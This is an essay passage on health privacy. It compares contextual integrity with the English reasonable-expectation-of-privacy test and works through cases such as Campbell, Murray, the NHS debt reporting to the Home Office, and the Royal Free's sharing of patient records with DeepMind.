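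Better scribes could help doctors treat people, so training them is consistent with the purposes of health care. But Nissenbaum's argument about lax access applies more strongly here, because the patient has to worry about who might hear the recording years later. The vendor may also be able to train its models in other ways, such as with volunteers or actors. On these facts, the analyst should recommend against the training contract. The recommendation could change if ordinary consultations were the only way to train the program and the clinic had good evidence that patients still spoke freely.

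The clinic can also negotiate changes to the flow. Nissenbaum argues that the five parameters let regulators and designers adjust a flow precisely instead of only allowing or banning it. The clinic could change the information type by sending the vendor only a list of the words the doctor corrected. Or it could change the transmission principle by asking patients separately about training, after the consultation, and giving those who refuse the same service. Each change produces a different flow, which the analyst would have to evaluate.

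### Does the presumption protect unjust norms?

In the scribe example, the clinic had to show that the new practice was better than the old norm, which nobody had to defend. Critics call this conservative, and Nissenbaum described the theory as "inherently conservative" before adding the moral evaluation. That evaluation lets anyone overcome the presumption in favor of the old norm by showing that a new practice is morally superior.

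In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill extended the theory beyond privacy and counted its "principled presumptive conservatism" among its attractions. The idea resembles Chesterton's fence, the maxim that people should not tear down a fence until they know why somebody put it up. A norm that has lasted may be useful in ways nobody has noticed.

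Ibo van de Poel (2022) argued in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, much as the critical theorists did, that norms can also last because they suit powerful people, and added that such norms may be "deeply immoral". He was responding to O'Neill's broader version, but the objection also applies to Nissenbaum's theory because it contains the same presumption.

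Suppose that the doctors in a town have always discussed a married woman's diagnosis with her husband without asking her. A clinic then introduces an online portal that shows test results only to the patient. The portal departs from an entrenched norm, so the analyst records a presumptive violation and then evaluates the portal. It passes because it respects women's autonomy, treats wives and husbands equally and probably makes some women more willing to see a doctor. The clinic can therefore replace the unjust custom, although the evaluation takes some time.

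Suppose the clinic instead buys a system that automatically sends every wife's results to her husband. The sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle are unchanged. The analyst finds no departure, and someone following the nine steps literally would see nothing to overturn, even though the system makes the old injustice faster and harder to escape. Van de Poel worries most about this kind of case. He argues that technologies can reinforce existing injustices without breaking any norm and so remain "under the radar". Prégent likewise warns that a practice that nobody flags may never reach the moral evaluation.

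In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), O'Neill accepted that some harmful changes threaten no norm. She replied that her procedure also requires the evaluator to examine how a technology affects people's ends, and allows an appeal in the final step to ethical principles from outside the theory. An evaluator could therefore condemn the clinic's system even if everyone in the town accepted it. This is a reasonable way to avoid a bad result, but the judgment would then rest on the outside principles.

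Nissenbaum's theory does not endorse unjust norms, because it defines privacy as conformity to *legitimate* norms, and a norm that fails the three layers of evaluation is not legitimate. Her 2025 slides also include contested norms among those that need evaluating. So if one of the wives complains, the analyst must evaluate the custom and has good grounds to reject it. Van de Poel's objection still has some force, because somebody has to contest the norm first, and the people an old custom harms may be the least able to make themselves heard.

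Van de Poel also argues that changing norms too slowly can be more dangerous than changing them too quickly. His example is climate change, but a new epidemic could create the same problem if old confidentiality rules kept laboratories from sharing results quickly. O'Neill responds by varying the strength of the presumption. It should be strong for an old norm whose function people do not understand well, and weaker if the norm is recent, if people understand its function, or if circumstances have changed a lot since it arose. During an epidemic, the last two conditions might justify relaxing a particular reporting rule without giving up medical confidentiality in general.

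### What if people get used to a bad practice?

The legal scholar Lisa Austin warned that norms can also change for the worse. In 2003 she observed that people could become used to various forms of public surveillance. As Prégent summarizes her argument, a theory that takes entrenched norms as its benchmark could not then explain why the surveillance was wrong from a privacy perspective. Because Austin wrote a year before Nissenbaum's 2004 article, her objection is best read as a challenge to any account that bases privacy on social norms.

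Suppose the clinic signs the deletion contract. A year later the vendor asks to keep recordings for thirty days to check for errors, then for six months to handle complaints. Eventually it asks to use the stored recordings for training. Each request departs only slightly from current practice, and by the end patients and doctors are used to the vendor having the recordings. Deleting them would then be a departure from the entrenched norm.

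Diamantis thinks companies could exploit this weakness if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal standard. He describes a one-way ratchet. If a judge mistakenly forbids a data practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but if a judge mistakenly permits one, people come to expect it and their expectations become the new benchmark. This is a prediction about judges, and he has no decisions to test it against. He also concedes that rival theories may protect privacy no better. But Nissenbaum acknowledged the underlying problem in her 2010 book, writing that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that the strength of social contexts and their norms would prevent such shifts.

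The evaluation provides some protection, because the analyst can judge a practice by its effects as well as its familiarity. Even if everyone is used to the vendor's archive, it is still unfair for patients to bear the risk while the vendor takes most of the benefit. The argument about lax access helps less, because it depends on patients being afraid. Once they stop worrying about the recordings, they stop holding back, and the archive no longer interferes with their treatment. Habit therefore weakens the argument most distinctive of Nissenbaum's theory, so the analyst has to rely more on general values such as fairness and autonomy.

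A related objection concerns habits that technology has made more dangerous. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue in *What's Privacy Good for* that if posting photos and videos online has become normal, contextual integrity cannot identify a privacy violation in the practice, even though people can now use old videos to make deepfake pornography. But when someone feeds a video from a patient's public recovery diary into a deepfake program, that is a new flow, with a new recipient and a new transmission principle, and an analyst can object to it without objecting to the diary. In 2025 slides, Nissenbaum treats the scraping of public photographs by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in much the same way. The objection has more force when applied to the original posting, because the theory gives people little warning that a familiar habit has become risky.

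O'Neill's variable presumption helps guard against gradual change. The duty of medical confidentiality is centuries old, while the vendor's archive in the example is only a few years old, so the archive deserves little deference however familiar it feels. This safeguard weakens as the archive ages, and O'Neill warns that even recent digital technologies can become so embedded that people have reason to be careful about removing them.

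The result also depends on which earlier flow the analyst uses for comparison. Each of the vendor's requests looks minor next to last year's contract, but comparing the archive with the typed note shows every change at once: a new recipient, a recording of everything said in the room, and a use unrelated to the patient's own care. Nissenbaum's steps do not specify how far back an analyst should look, so a clinic that wants to catch this kind of drift has to keep a description of the original flow and compare each new request with it.

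## What makes an expectation of privacy reasonable, and from whose point of view?

Patients who are used to a vendor keeping recordings of their consultations have, in one sense, come to expect it. An analyst using contextual integrity can still call this practice unfair. The reasonable-expectations standard looks more vulnerable because it relies on what people expect, which changes with habit, though how vulnerable it is depends on what "expect" means.

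### Two senses of "expect"

An expectation can be a prediction, as when a person expects rain, or a claim about what others owe, as when a teacher tells a noisy class that she expects silence, even if she is fairly sure she won't get it. Lawyers mostly use "reasonable expectation of privacy" in the second sense, but the phrase can also be read in the first, and much of the trouble with the standard comes from confusing the two.

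Suppose burglars have broken into every house on a street except one. The owner of the last house expects to be burgled too, and she is, but she still has a right to her television and a claim against the thieves.

A person can also expect privacy without having a right to it. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a burglar in a summer cabin out of season, who has good reason to think nobody will disturb him but no right to be left alone. A nurse who looks up her neighbour's record on a quiet night shift is in much the same position. She may be confident that nobody will check, but the hospital does not wrong her by checking.

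The American law professor Orin Kerr discussed the cabin burglar in *What Makes an Expectation of Privacy "Reasonable"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). He was responding to Chief Justice John Roberts, who had wondered aloud, in a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, whether people would say such tracking violated their privacy. Kerr thought Roberts had mistaken a legal term of art for a question about public opinion. He prefers "legitimate expectation", which the Supreme Court uses interchangeably with "reasonable expectation", because it is less likely to mislead.

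The phrase comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had listened to a man's calls from outside a public phone booth. Justice Harlan proposed asking whether the man had actually expected privacy and whether society was prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. American courts still use the test to decide when police surveillance counts as a search under the Constitution. Tokson (2019) reports a growing recognition that the question is "inescapably normative", meaning that judges must decide when people should have privacy rather than simply find out whether they expect it.

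European data protection law uses similar language. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain the law without creating separate rules, organisations should consider people's reasonable expectations when they rely on their own "legitimate interests" or want to use data for a new purpose. Under Recital 47, the question is whether a person can reasonably expect, when an organisation collects the data, that it may be processed for a given purpose. This test is more about what the person could predict than what they are entitled to.

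### Campbell and Murray

The English test comes from a case about treatment for addiction. In 2001 the Mirror newspaper revealed that the model Naomi Campbell was attending meetings of Narcotics Anonymous, a self-help group, and printed a photograph of her outside one, taken secretly from a parked car. Campbell had publicly denied using drugs, so she accepted that the paper could report that she was addicted and getting help. She objected to it publishing the name of the group, the details of her attendance and the photograph.

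Naomi Campbell won by three votes to two in the House of Lords' *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004). The judges agreed on the principles but disagreed about how to apply them to her case. Lord Nicholls, who would have ruled for the newspaper, set out the test that later courts adopted. He said the "touchstone" of private life was whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the facts disclosed.

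A court that finds a reasonable expectation of privacy then asks whether something else, such as the freedom of the press, outweighs it. Lord Nicholls warned judges to keep these two questions separate. He was wary of the American test of whether publication would be "highly offensive", because it sets a higher bar and brings the public interest into the first question. Keeping them separate matters because a defendant who wins on the first question never has to justify what it did.

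Four years later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Ltd* (2008) set out how to answer the first question. A photographer with a long lens had taken a picture of David Murray, the 19-month-old son of the author J.K. Rowling, as his parents pushed him along an Edinburgh street, and a Sunday newspaper had printed it. A High Court judge threw out the claim that the parents brought in their son's name, but the appeal judges allowed it to go to trial. They held that a court must look at all the circumstances, including:

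- the characteristics of the person making the claim
- what the person was doing, and where
- the nature and purpose of the intrusion
- whether consent was missing, and whether the intruder knew this or could have worked it out
- the effect on the person
- how the information reached the publisher, and for what purposes

The judges described David's expectation as the view of a reasonable person in his position, who "would feel that the Photograph should not be published". Expectation in this sense concerns how others should behave. As a prediction, the claim would have looked weak, because photographers had been waiting outside the family's house in the months before the picture appeared in the paper.

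In 2022, the UK Supreme Court confirmed both parts of the approach in *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)*. According to the court's summary, it is well established that a claim for misuse of private information goes through the two stages. The court also endorsed the list from *Murray* but treated it as open-ended, according to Panopticon's legal commentary *Bloomberg v ZXC*.

### Three points of view

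The words "reasonable person" don't specify that person's point of view. In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*, Taylor and Wilson (2019) consider the English cases together and distinguish three points of view that a court could adopt.

One possible point of view is the recipient's. Lord Nicholls wrote in *Campbell* that a duty of confidence binds someone who receives information that the person "knows or ought to know" is fairly regarded as confidential. On this view, a court would ask whether the psychiatrist who reads the depressed patient's diagnosis knows or ought to know that it is confidential.

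Another possible point of view is that of an outside observer, such as a newspaper reader. The lower appeal court had adopted it in Campbell's case, reasoning that a reader who already knew Campbell was an addict in treatment would not find it offensive to learn that the treatment took place at Narcotics Anonymous.

Lord Hope called that approach wrong and "quite unreal". He said a court should ask what a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities would feel in the claimant's position, which for an ill claimant means imagining a reasonable person who needs the treatment. Where a healthy reader sees a minor detail, a recovering addict sees that somebody has followed her to a meeting and is willing to tell the press, and she may stop going. The choice between these points of view largely explains why the two courts disagreed about whether the details were private.

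Lord Hope's view has prevailed, although the recipient's knowledge still matters. Baroness Hale, another judge in the majority, said that the balancing of interests can begin once the publisher knows or ought to know that the other person reasonably expects confidentiality. Whether the information is private therefore depends on the affected person's position, while the recipient's knowledge helps determine who must respect that privacy.

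The test is still objective. A patient who is genuinely distressed that a receptionist knows her date of birth will not succeed on that basis alone, because the law does not protect the unduly sensitive. A person also does not need to have any feelings about the matter. The *Murray* judges were willing to attribute expectations to David, a toddler with no views on photography, partly because his parents had protected him from publicity. By the same reasoning, a court could attribute expectations to a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia.

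### Taylor and Wilson's alternative to implied consent

The cases above involved newspapers and picture agencies, but health records mostly pass between professionals who must also keep them confidential. Taylor and Wilson argue that the same test should govern those disclosures too, and that it would be a more honest basis for them than implied consent.

English guidance lets doctors rely on implied consent for direct care, and Taylor and Wilson accept that such consent can be real. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection has agreed to it without speaking, and one who accepts a referral has agreed to let the specialist see the relevant notes. But they distinguish this from presumed consent, where the patient has not agreed and someone assumes she would have.

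They argue that the health service has stretched the first idea to cover the second. Patients probably do not know about all the uses of their data that depend on their implied consent, and the guidance requires only that they have "ready access" to information about those uses. A 2013 review led by Fiona Caldicott, who later became the first National Data Guardian, tried to contain the problem by limiting implied consent to direct care. This unintentionally encouraged organisations to call more of their activities direct care, as a London hospital trust did when it gave 1.6 million patients' records to Google DeepMind to develop and test an app.

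The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, treats patients as having implicitly consented to local clinical audit, in which a hospital checks the quality of its own treatment. If a patient objects and cannot be persuaded, the Council's guidance tells doctors to remove her from the audit "if practicable". If it isn't practicable, the audit uses her data despite her objection, and it is hard to see how her consent could justify that.

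Under Taylor and Wilson's alternative, a patient who asks her family doctor for help and agrees to see a psychiatrist has no reasonable expectation that the doctor will hide the relevant notes from the psychiatrist. She probably expects the doctor to share them, since patients get frustrated when they have to repeat their story at every appointment. Sharing the notes with the psychiatrist therefore breaches no duty, even if no one can identify when she consented. She still has a reasonable expectation of privacy against her employer and neighbours, because the expectation depends on who receives the information.

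Taylor and Wilson do not think that a lack of surprise is enough. Lord Hoffmann said in *Campbell* that the law now protects human autonomy and dignity, and Taylor and Wilson treat these values as limits on what can count as an absence of reasonable expectation. At a minimum, patients should probably have an accessible way to opt out. Because failing to opt out is weaker evidence than agreeing, they also want some positive sign that the use suits the patient, for example that it serves her own care or fits preferences she has expressed elsewhere. If these signs are missing, the organisation has to show that the public interest justifies the disclosure.

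Direct care meets these conditions more easily than secondary use does. Taylor and Wilson do not rule out secondary uses, but they want any extension to be cautious, gradual and based on firm evidence. In 2015, the Court of Appeal held that most patients who had received a warning had no reasonable expectation that the health service would keep certain details from immigration officials. Taylor and Wilson doubt that the conditions were met in that case.

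The proposal also fits the National Data Guardian's idea of "no surprises", that organisations should use identifiable information only in ways that patients would not be surprised to discover. Taylor and Wilson read this as asking any organisation that wants to use patients' data what it has done to make sure people have reason to expect the use and that they accept it. They think the answers must rest partly on evidence, such as the citizens' jury the Guardian sponsored to find out what patients expect, and partly on public discussion of what patients ought to be able to expect from the health service.

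Under implied consent, a patient's explicit refusal settles the matter, at least in theory, but under an objective test a court could find that a reasonable patient would expect the disclosure even though this one objected to it. Taylor and Wilson admit this difficulty and reply that current practice is not much better, as the audit example shows. That is a fair description of practice, but unless the new test comes with a right to opt out, a patient could lose the one power that consent, properly understood, gives her.

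### The professional's conscience

The law firm Linklaters reached a different answer when it audited the London trust's work with DeepMind. It argued that the key question about a breach of confidence is whether the use would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. This test, which takes the recipient's point of view, comes from *Source Informatics* (1999), in which the Court of Appeal allowed pharmacists to pass anonymised prescription data to a company that wanted to sell it.

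The test has some attractions. Doctors know far more than patients about how hospitals handle records, and many take confidentiality very seriously. Their consciences need not weaken as patients get used to poor treatment. Linklaters also argued that the newer privacy cases mostly concern strangers, such as newspapers, while a doctor and patient already have a relationship that imposes duties. Some scholars agree that medical confidentiality is still based on older principles of fairness between the parties.

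Taylor and Wilson answer that the law has changed since *Source Informatics*, which was decided before the Human Rights Act took effect in 2000. The Act brought the European Convention on Human Rights into domestic law, including Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. Later judges have rarely cited the case. The conscience test is also hard to apply. As the appeal judge Stephen Sedley observed, one person may "lose sleep a lot more readily than another" over the same disclosure without either being unreasonable. He preferred to ask whether a disclosure was proportionate, because lawyers can give people useful advice about that.

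Their other reason is that the patient's autonomy is at stake, so the patient's position should count. Mourby (2025), in *Private by default*, agrees, and adds that human rights would be of little use if they stopped applying whenever officials had a clear conscience. That seems a sound objection to making conscience the only test. A hospital could still ask its staff whether a planned disclosure troubles them, since an uneasy doctor may notice something that a patient cannot.

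### Can a notice lower the standard?

If "expect" means "predict", a clinic can remove a patient's reasonable expectation of privacy, and with it her protection, by putting up a poster announcing that it shares patients' records with "commercial partners". A patient who would have been astonished to learn of the sharing the day before has no grounds for surprise once the poster is up, although the sharing is the same.

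According to the circularity objection, the law protects whatever privacy people expect, but those expectations depend on what organisations do and announce. Organisations can therefore reduce the protection by doing more with people's data and announcing it. On this reading, the standard is weaker than the notice and consent model it was supposed to improve on, because a clinic no longer even needs a signature.

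Habit can also change what people expect. Nissenbaum quotes a comment to the US government in which Google said that the rapid introduction of new internet services drives "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations". Google was arguing for flexible rules. Nissenbaum points out that, on this account, companies' services shape the very expectations that are supposed to constrain them.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered what would happen if the government announced on national television that officers could from then on enter any home without a warrant. People might stop expecting privacy at home, but the court did not accept that they would lose their constitutional protection. Kerr explains in *Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law?* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the court suggested replacing the usual test with a purely "normative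 inquiry" in such a case.

That answer blocks the poster, but the court then needs another basis for deciding what people are entitled to. The *Rakas* court noted that earlier rulings could not be the only basis, since judges would then be protecting whatever judges had already protected. It suggested property law and "understandings that are recognized and permitted by society", the second of which gives judges a lot of discretion.

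Mourby sees that room as the main problem. English judges have long personified reasonableness as "the man on the Clapham omnibus", an imaginary London bus passenger. The Supreme Court judge Lord Reed explained that calling real passengers as witnesses would be pointless, because the reasonable man is a legal standard that the court itself applies. Taylor and Wilson's surveys and citizens' juries could therefore influence a judge, who would be free to ignore them. The surveys and juries may have more effect on professional guidance, whose writers can consult anyone they like.

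Mourby also argues that in recent cases about health records, English judges have confused what patients could anticipate with what they were entitled to. She proposes a legal presumption that patients have a reasonable expectation of privacy whenever someone uses their identifiable records for anything other than their care. A patient would only have to show that the information came from such a record. The organisation would then have to provide evidence to the contrary, for example that the patient had already published the information herself, or justify the use as necessary and proportionate. The clinic with the poster would have to explain why its commercial partners needed the records.

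The main obstacle to a legal presumption of privacy in medical records is *Bloomberg*. The Supreme Court held there that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy before they are charged, but declined to call this a legal presumption. Mourby replies that the court was not considering medical records, where the case for a presumption is stronger. She also points to the European Court of Human Rights, which treats reasonable expectations as a significant but not conclusive factor in applying Article 8. That court held that the French state's retention of records of psychiatric admissions engaged Article 8, so France had to justify it, and found that the retention was justified.

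Taylor and Wilson can partly answer the poster objection, since they give notice less weight than consent and also require an opt-out and some sign that the use suits the patient. Selling her record would probably fail the last condition. Their standard avoids circularity by relying largely on autonomy and dignity, with the absence of surprise as only one condition among several.

### How the two standards compare

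Many of the same facts matter under both contextual integrity and the reasonable-expectations standard. The table matches the circumstances from *Murray* with the closest parts of Nissenbaum's theory, using the example of a family doctor who tells a patient's employer about the patient's depression diagnosis.

| Circumstance in *Murray* | Nearest part of contextual integrity | The doctor tells the employer |
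|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the person | Data subject | She is a patient with a mental illness |
| What she was doing, and where | Context | She was seeking treatment in a consulting room |
| Nature and purpose of the intrusion | Recipient, and the proposed sixth parameter for use | The employer wants to decide whether to promote her |
| Absence of consent | Transmission principle | She did not agree, and the doctor knew it |
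| Effect on her | Evaluation of interests | She may lose the promotion and avoid doctors |
| How and why the information was obtained | Sender, and the transmission principle of the earlier flow | The doctor heard it in confidence in order to treat her |

The *Murray* list omits the type of information, although judges in *Campbell* treated details of medical treatment as private almost by definition. Australia's new statutory privacy claim lets courts consider the nature of the information, including whether it concerns health (Taylor, 2025, *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, lecture slides).

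The standards also treat surprise differently. Nissenbaum writes that informational norms "model privacy expectations", so for her, surprise is a sign that a norm has been broken. The "no surprises" approach aims to prevent surprise itself, which an organisation can sometimes do by telling people in advance about a practice that still breaks the norms of medical care.

Nissenbaum also denies that every expectation deserves to be met, and this is contextual integrity's most useful contribution to the reasonable expectations standard. If a town's doctors have always told husbands about their wives' illnesses, both husbands and wives will expect them to do so. An analyst can still reject the custom, because contextual integrity's moral evaluation gives grounds other than habit for deciding which expectations count.

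The reasonable-expectations standard requires someone to judge from the affected person's position. If a doctor told a woman's husband about her health, a court would ask how a reasonable woman in her position would feel about it, and the husband's expectations would not settle the question. Contextual integrity has no fixed viewpoint, so an analyst may learn a context's norms mainly from the people who run it.

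An analyst who asked only clinicians about having doctors' letters typed overseas, for instance, could find that the practice conforms to an entrenched norm. The reasonable-expectations standard reveals that the practice would surprise the patient and gives the hospital a reason to tell her. Contextual integrity is better suited to the separate question of whether the practice is good once she knows about it, because it compares the effects on patients, staff and the quality of care.

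The standard can also take account of an individual's circumstances, which general norms do not. The same disclosure might be reasonable for most patients but not for a child or for someone whose abusive partner works at the hospital. In England the standard has legal force, so a patient who satisfies it can win damages in court if nothing outweighs her claim, as Campbell did when she was awarded £3,500.

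Judges already bring the two standards together when they decide what a person could reasonably expect of a social institution by considering what it is for, as Nissenbaum recommends. Lord Hope held that the details of Campbell's meetings were private partly because addicts attend in the belief that they can do so anonymously, and the therapy suffers if others expose them. Baroness Hale quoted the European Court of Human Rights on the need to preserve patients' confidence in the health services. Taylor's slides describe an Australian judge who, in a case about a broadcast identifying a rape victim, considered whether publicity would discourage other victims from going to the police.

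But none of them had to reason that way. Taylor notes that a court could instead take its norms from human rights law, community standards or public policy, none of which is certain to match the values of the people whose data are at stake. He concludes that the test will protect patients in a way they have reason to trust only if judges can show that they understand what those patients care about.

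## What happened when the test was applied to NHS records?

In two cases, English courts have applied the reasonable-expectations test to patient records that the NHS passed on in bulk. In one, hospitals reported patients' debts to the immigration authorities. In the other, a hospital trust gave the records of about 1.6 million people to a Google company. The patients lost both cases at the first stage of the test, where the court asks whether they had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

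### Patients' debts and the Home Office

Panopticon's *Privacy, Patients and Payments* describes the regulations under which the NHS can charge people who do not ordinarily live in the United Kingdom for treatment. In 2011 the government changed the Immigration Rules so that an unpaid NHS debt could count against someone who wanted to enter or stay in the country. If a patient owed more than £1,000 and did not pay within three months, the NHS could send her details to the health secretary, who passed them to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. The details were listed in spreadsheets and included her name, date of birth, address, nationality and travel document number, the size and date of the debt, and the NHS body she owed. The spreadsheets were not supposed to reveal her illness or treatment.

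Four patients, known only as W, X, Y and Z, challenged the arrangement. According to Legal Action Group's case summary, *R (W, X, Y, Z) v Secretary of State for Health*, they argued that the disclosures breached their confidentiality and right to private life, and that the NHS had no power to make them. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, joined the appeal because it was concerned about the medical duty of confidence.

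Mourby describes the case of Z, who had permission to visit her husband in the UK. Border officials refused her entry anyway, apparently because she was pregnant, and detained her. They later released her, and she gave birth in December 2011. The NHS charged her £2,550 for maternity care and reported the debt to the border authorities.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the patients in 2015. The judges treated reasonable expectation of privacy as the test for both confidentiality and privacy, and asked what a patient could expect of these particular recipients. If a hospital warned a patient before treatment that it might report an unpaid debt to the Home Office, she could not have "any, still less any reasonable, expectation" that it would keep the debt to itself. The judges concluded that the information was generally not private in relation to the health secretary and the Home Office.

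The judges said that patients were "generally" warned, but some may not have been, because the official guidance treated warnings only as best practice. The judges also reasoned that anyone liable to charges will expect the NHS to take "steps" to enforce payment, which could cover patients who had not been warned. Mourby objects that "steps" is too vague. A patient may well expect reminder letters without expecting officials to detain her at an airport.

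This reasoning largely treats "expect" as meaning "predict", so it comes close to letting a clinic remove its patients' privacy by putting up a poster. The barrister Timothy Pitt-Payne, who later represented the patients in the Google case, called this part of the ruling surprising. He asked whether a hospital could also publish medical records on the internet as long as it told patients first. Mourby adds that a person who foresees an intrusion into her home does not thereby lose her right to privacy there. The actual disclosures were much narrower, since a few non-clinical details went to a government department, but the argument about warnings does not depend on their scope.

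### Scope and justification

A court can reject a privacy claim because the right does not cover the information, or because something else justifies disclosing information that the right does cover. Taylor and Wilson describe these as internal and external limits on the right. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same structure. Its first paragraph sets out the right, and its second allows a public authority to interfere with it only if the interference is lawful and necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime. If a court finds that the right does not cover the information, the authority never has to show that a smaller disclosure would have been insufficient.

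Mourby illustrates the difference with *W v Egdell*, a 1989 case about a psychiatric patient who had killed four people and was still interested in making bombs. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had a right to confidentiality, but held that the danger he might pose if released justified disclosing information about him to the Home Office. In the 2015 case, people whose only fault was owing money for medical care had no such right to begin with.

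The 2015 court did consider justification as an alternative, and found that the disclosures would have passed. Mourby considers that part of the judgment too brief and too focused on how reasonable the patients were. A fuller inquiry might have examined risks like those Z faced. Her name and the size of her debt revealed nothing about her health, but in the Home Office's hands they could lead to her detention with a new baby or her separation from her husband. Either would seriously affect her family life, which Article 8 also protects.

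### What happened to the scheme

Ministers later used similar reasoning to defend another arrangement, under which NHS Digital, the health service's national data body, gave patients' details to the Home Office. They told Parliament's Health Committee that people who use a taxpayer-funded service could not reasonably expect the government to keep their non-medical data from other officials. After criticism from the committee and a public consultation, the Home Office agreed in May 2018 to concentrate on criminal offenders.

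Mourby treats this as the end of the sharing that W, X, Y and Z challenged. But the sources she cites concern the agreement with NHS Digital, which seems to have been separate from the debt reports, so the change does not show that hospitals stopped reporting debtors.

In 2023 the High Court ruled that border officials had acted unlawfully when they detained NHS debtors travelling with young children. One woman owed money for treatment after several miscarriages and a stillbirth. Officials held her for six hours with a baby and told her she should have brought food for it. The court based its decision on public bodies' duty to consider equality, because the debtors were disproportionately women. It did not decide whether the detentions breached Article 8.

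### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The other case began with an attempt to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, earlier than hospitals usually did. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, told an NHS ethics committee that the condition was associated with up to 100,000 hospital deaths a year in the UK, and that the right care could prevent up to 30 per cent of those deaths. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals, had been supplying data to a detection project at University College London. When that project ended in 2015, the trust and the university asked DeepMind to build a new system.

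The facts come mainly from the High Court judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), which relied largely on evidence from Google's side. DeepMind built Streams, an iPhone app that alerted hospital clinicians when changes in a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, suggested kidney injury. It also gave them quick access to the patient's history. The alerts came from a standard NHS decision tree and used no artificial intelligence.

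The trust and Google signed an information-sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. In October the trust transferred a batch of past records to DeepMind and redirected a live data feed that had previously gone to the university. The records included:

- admissions, discharges and transfers between wards
- orders for tests and X-rays, and their results
- codes for earlier diagnoses and procedures
- in some cases, free-text notes by hospital staff

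A message could also include the patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin. Some of the people had never been treated at the trust's hospitals and were in the data only because their family doctors had sent blood samples to its laboratories. The agreement covered five years of past records, but the trust sent four at most because much of the older data was unusable.

The trust did not tell the patients, ask for their consent or give them a chance to opt out. The scale of the transfer became public on 29 April 2016, when Hal Hodson reported in New Scientist that the data would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions.

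The parties disagree about what the records were for. Taylor and Wilson originally wrote in their 2019 article that the trust had shared them to develop and test the app. In a 2020 correction, they noted that the trust maintains it shared them only for clinical safety testing. The agreement also allowed other uses, including analysis to support diagnosis and treatment "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In a memorandum signed in January 2016, the parties envisaged a five-year partnership. Google maintains that the wider project never went ahead and that it used the records only for Streams.

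The amount of testing is also in dispute. DeepMind designed the app and ran its first tests with made-up patients. Between December 2015 and December 2016, clinicians compared the app's alerts with their own diagnoses of real patients. A doctor who had worked on Streams estimated that they opened the records of 200 to 300 people to do this, although the system held all the transferred data at the time. Streams went live in February 2017 and, by Google's estimate, produced about 52,000 alerts. The trust stopped using it for kidney injury in late 2019 and had stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

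### The Commissioner and the auditors

Elizabeth Denham, who enforced UK data protection law as Information Commissioner, announced on 3 July 2017 that the processing of about 1.6 million patients' data for safety testing had not fully complied with the Data Protection Act 1998. She found that the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, had breached four of the Act's principles. She rejected its argument that the testing was direct care, for which it could rely on implied consent.

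Denham also considered what patients could expect. Someone who had come to the emergency department in the previous five years, or had an X-ray, but had little other contact with the trust "would not reasonably expect their data to be accessible to a ..." testing a new app, she said, however good its aims. DeepMind responded that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and focused too much on what clinicians wanted.

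As part of its response, the trust commissioned the law firm Linklaters to audit Streams. In May 2018 Linklaters concluded that neither the testing nor the operation of the app had breached the trust's duty of confidence. Besides applying the conscience test, it considered patients' expectations, and suggested that a patient would expect a hospital to test a system properly before using it. A reasonable member of the public might think this obvious.

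Mourby thinks the question was loaded. Most people would want a hospital to test its software, but far fewer would assume that testing a kidney app involved giving a Google company the HIV status of people with healthy kidneys. The National Data Guardian also rejected the audit's view of the testing, in a letter to the Commissioner in August 2018. She had already said that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it.

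### The patient who sank the group claim

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group. He first brought a claim under data protection law, but dropped it in January 2022 after the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim on behalf of iPhone users in *Lloyd v Google*. In April 2022 he began a new claim for misuse of private information.

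Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with "the same interest" in a claim. Members of the group do not have to sign up, or even know about the case. But a court cannot assess 1.6 million people's losses one by one in such an action, so he asked only for a minimum sum for each member, to compensate them for losing control of their information. Both sides accepted, following *Lloyd*, that the action could proceed only if every member had a realistic claim.

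As a result, the court had to consider the person with the weakest claim, whom the lawyers called the "lowest common denominator". Prismall could not rely on the HIV diagnoses, the abortions or his own long treatment, because other members of the group did not share them. Williams was left with an imaginary patient who:

- went to one of the hospitals once, for a condition with no particular sensitivity or stigma
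- left a record that said little or nothing about that condition
- had already made the relevant information public
- suffered no upset, only the loss of control

Williams decided that this patient had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy, and struck out the claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal agreed on 11 December 2024. In *Prismall v Google*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) gave the example of someone who posts on social media that she went to Chase Farm, one of the trust's hospitals, with a suspected broken leg, that it was only bruised, and that the doctor gave her a painkiller. If her record contains nothing else, she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

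Pitt-Payne argued for Prismall that all information from a doctor's relationship with a patient is private unless it is used for direct care, whatever it contains and whoever else knows it. Both courts rejected this. A claim for misuse of private information must meet a threshold of seriousness, and Williams did not want every bland hospital letter sent to the wrong address to count as a breach of human rights. That worry is sensible for misdirected letters but has less force against a deliberate transfer of 1.6 million records.

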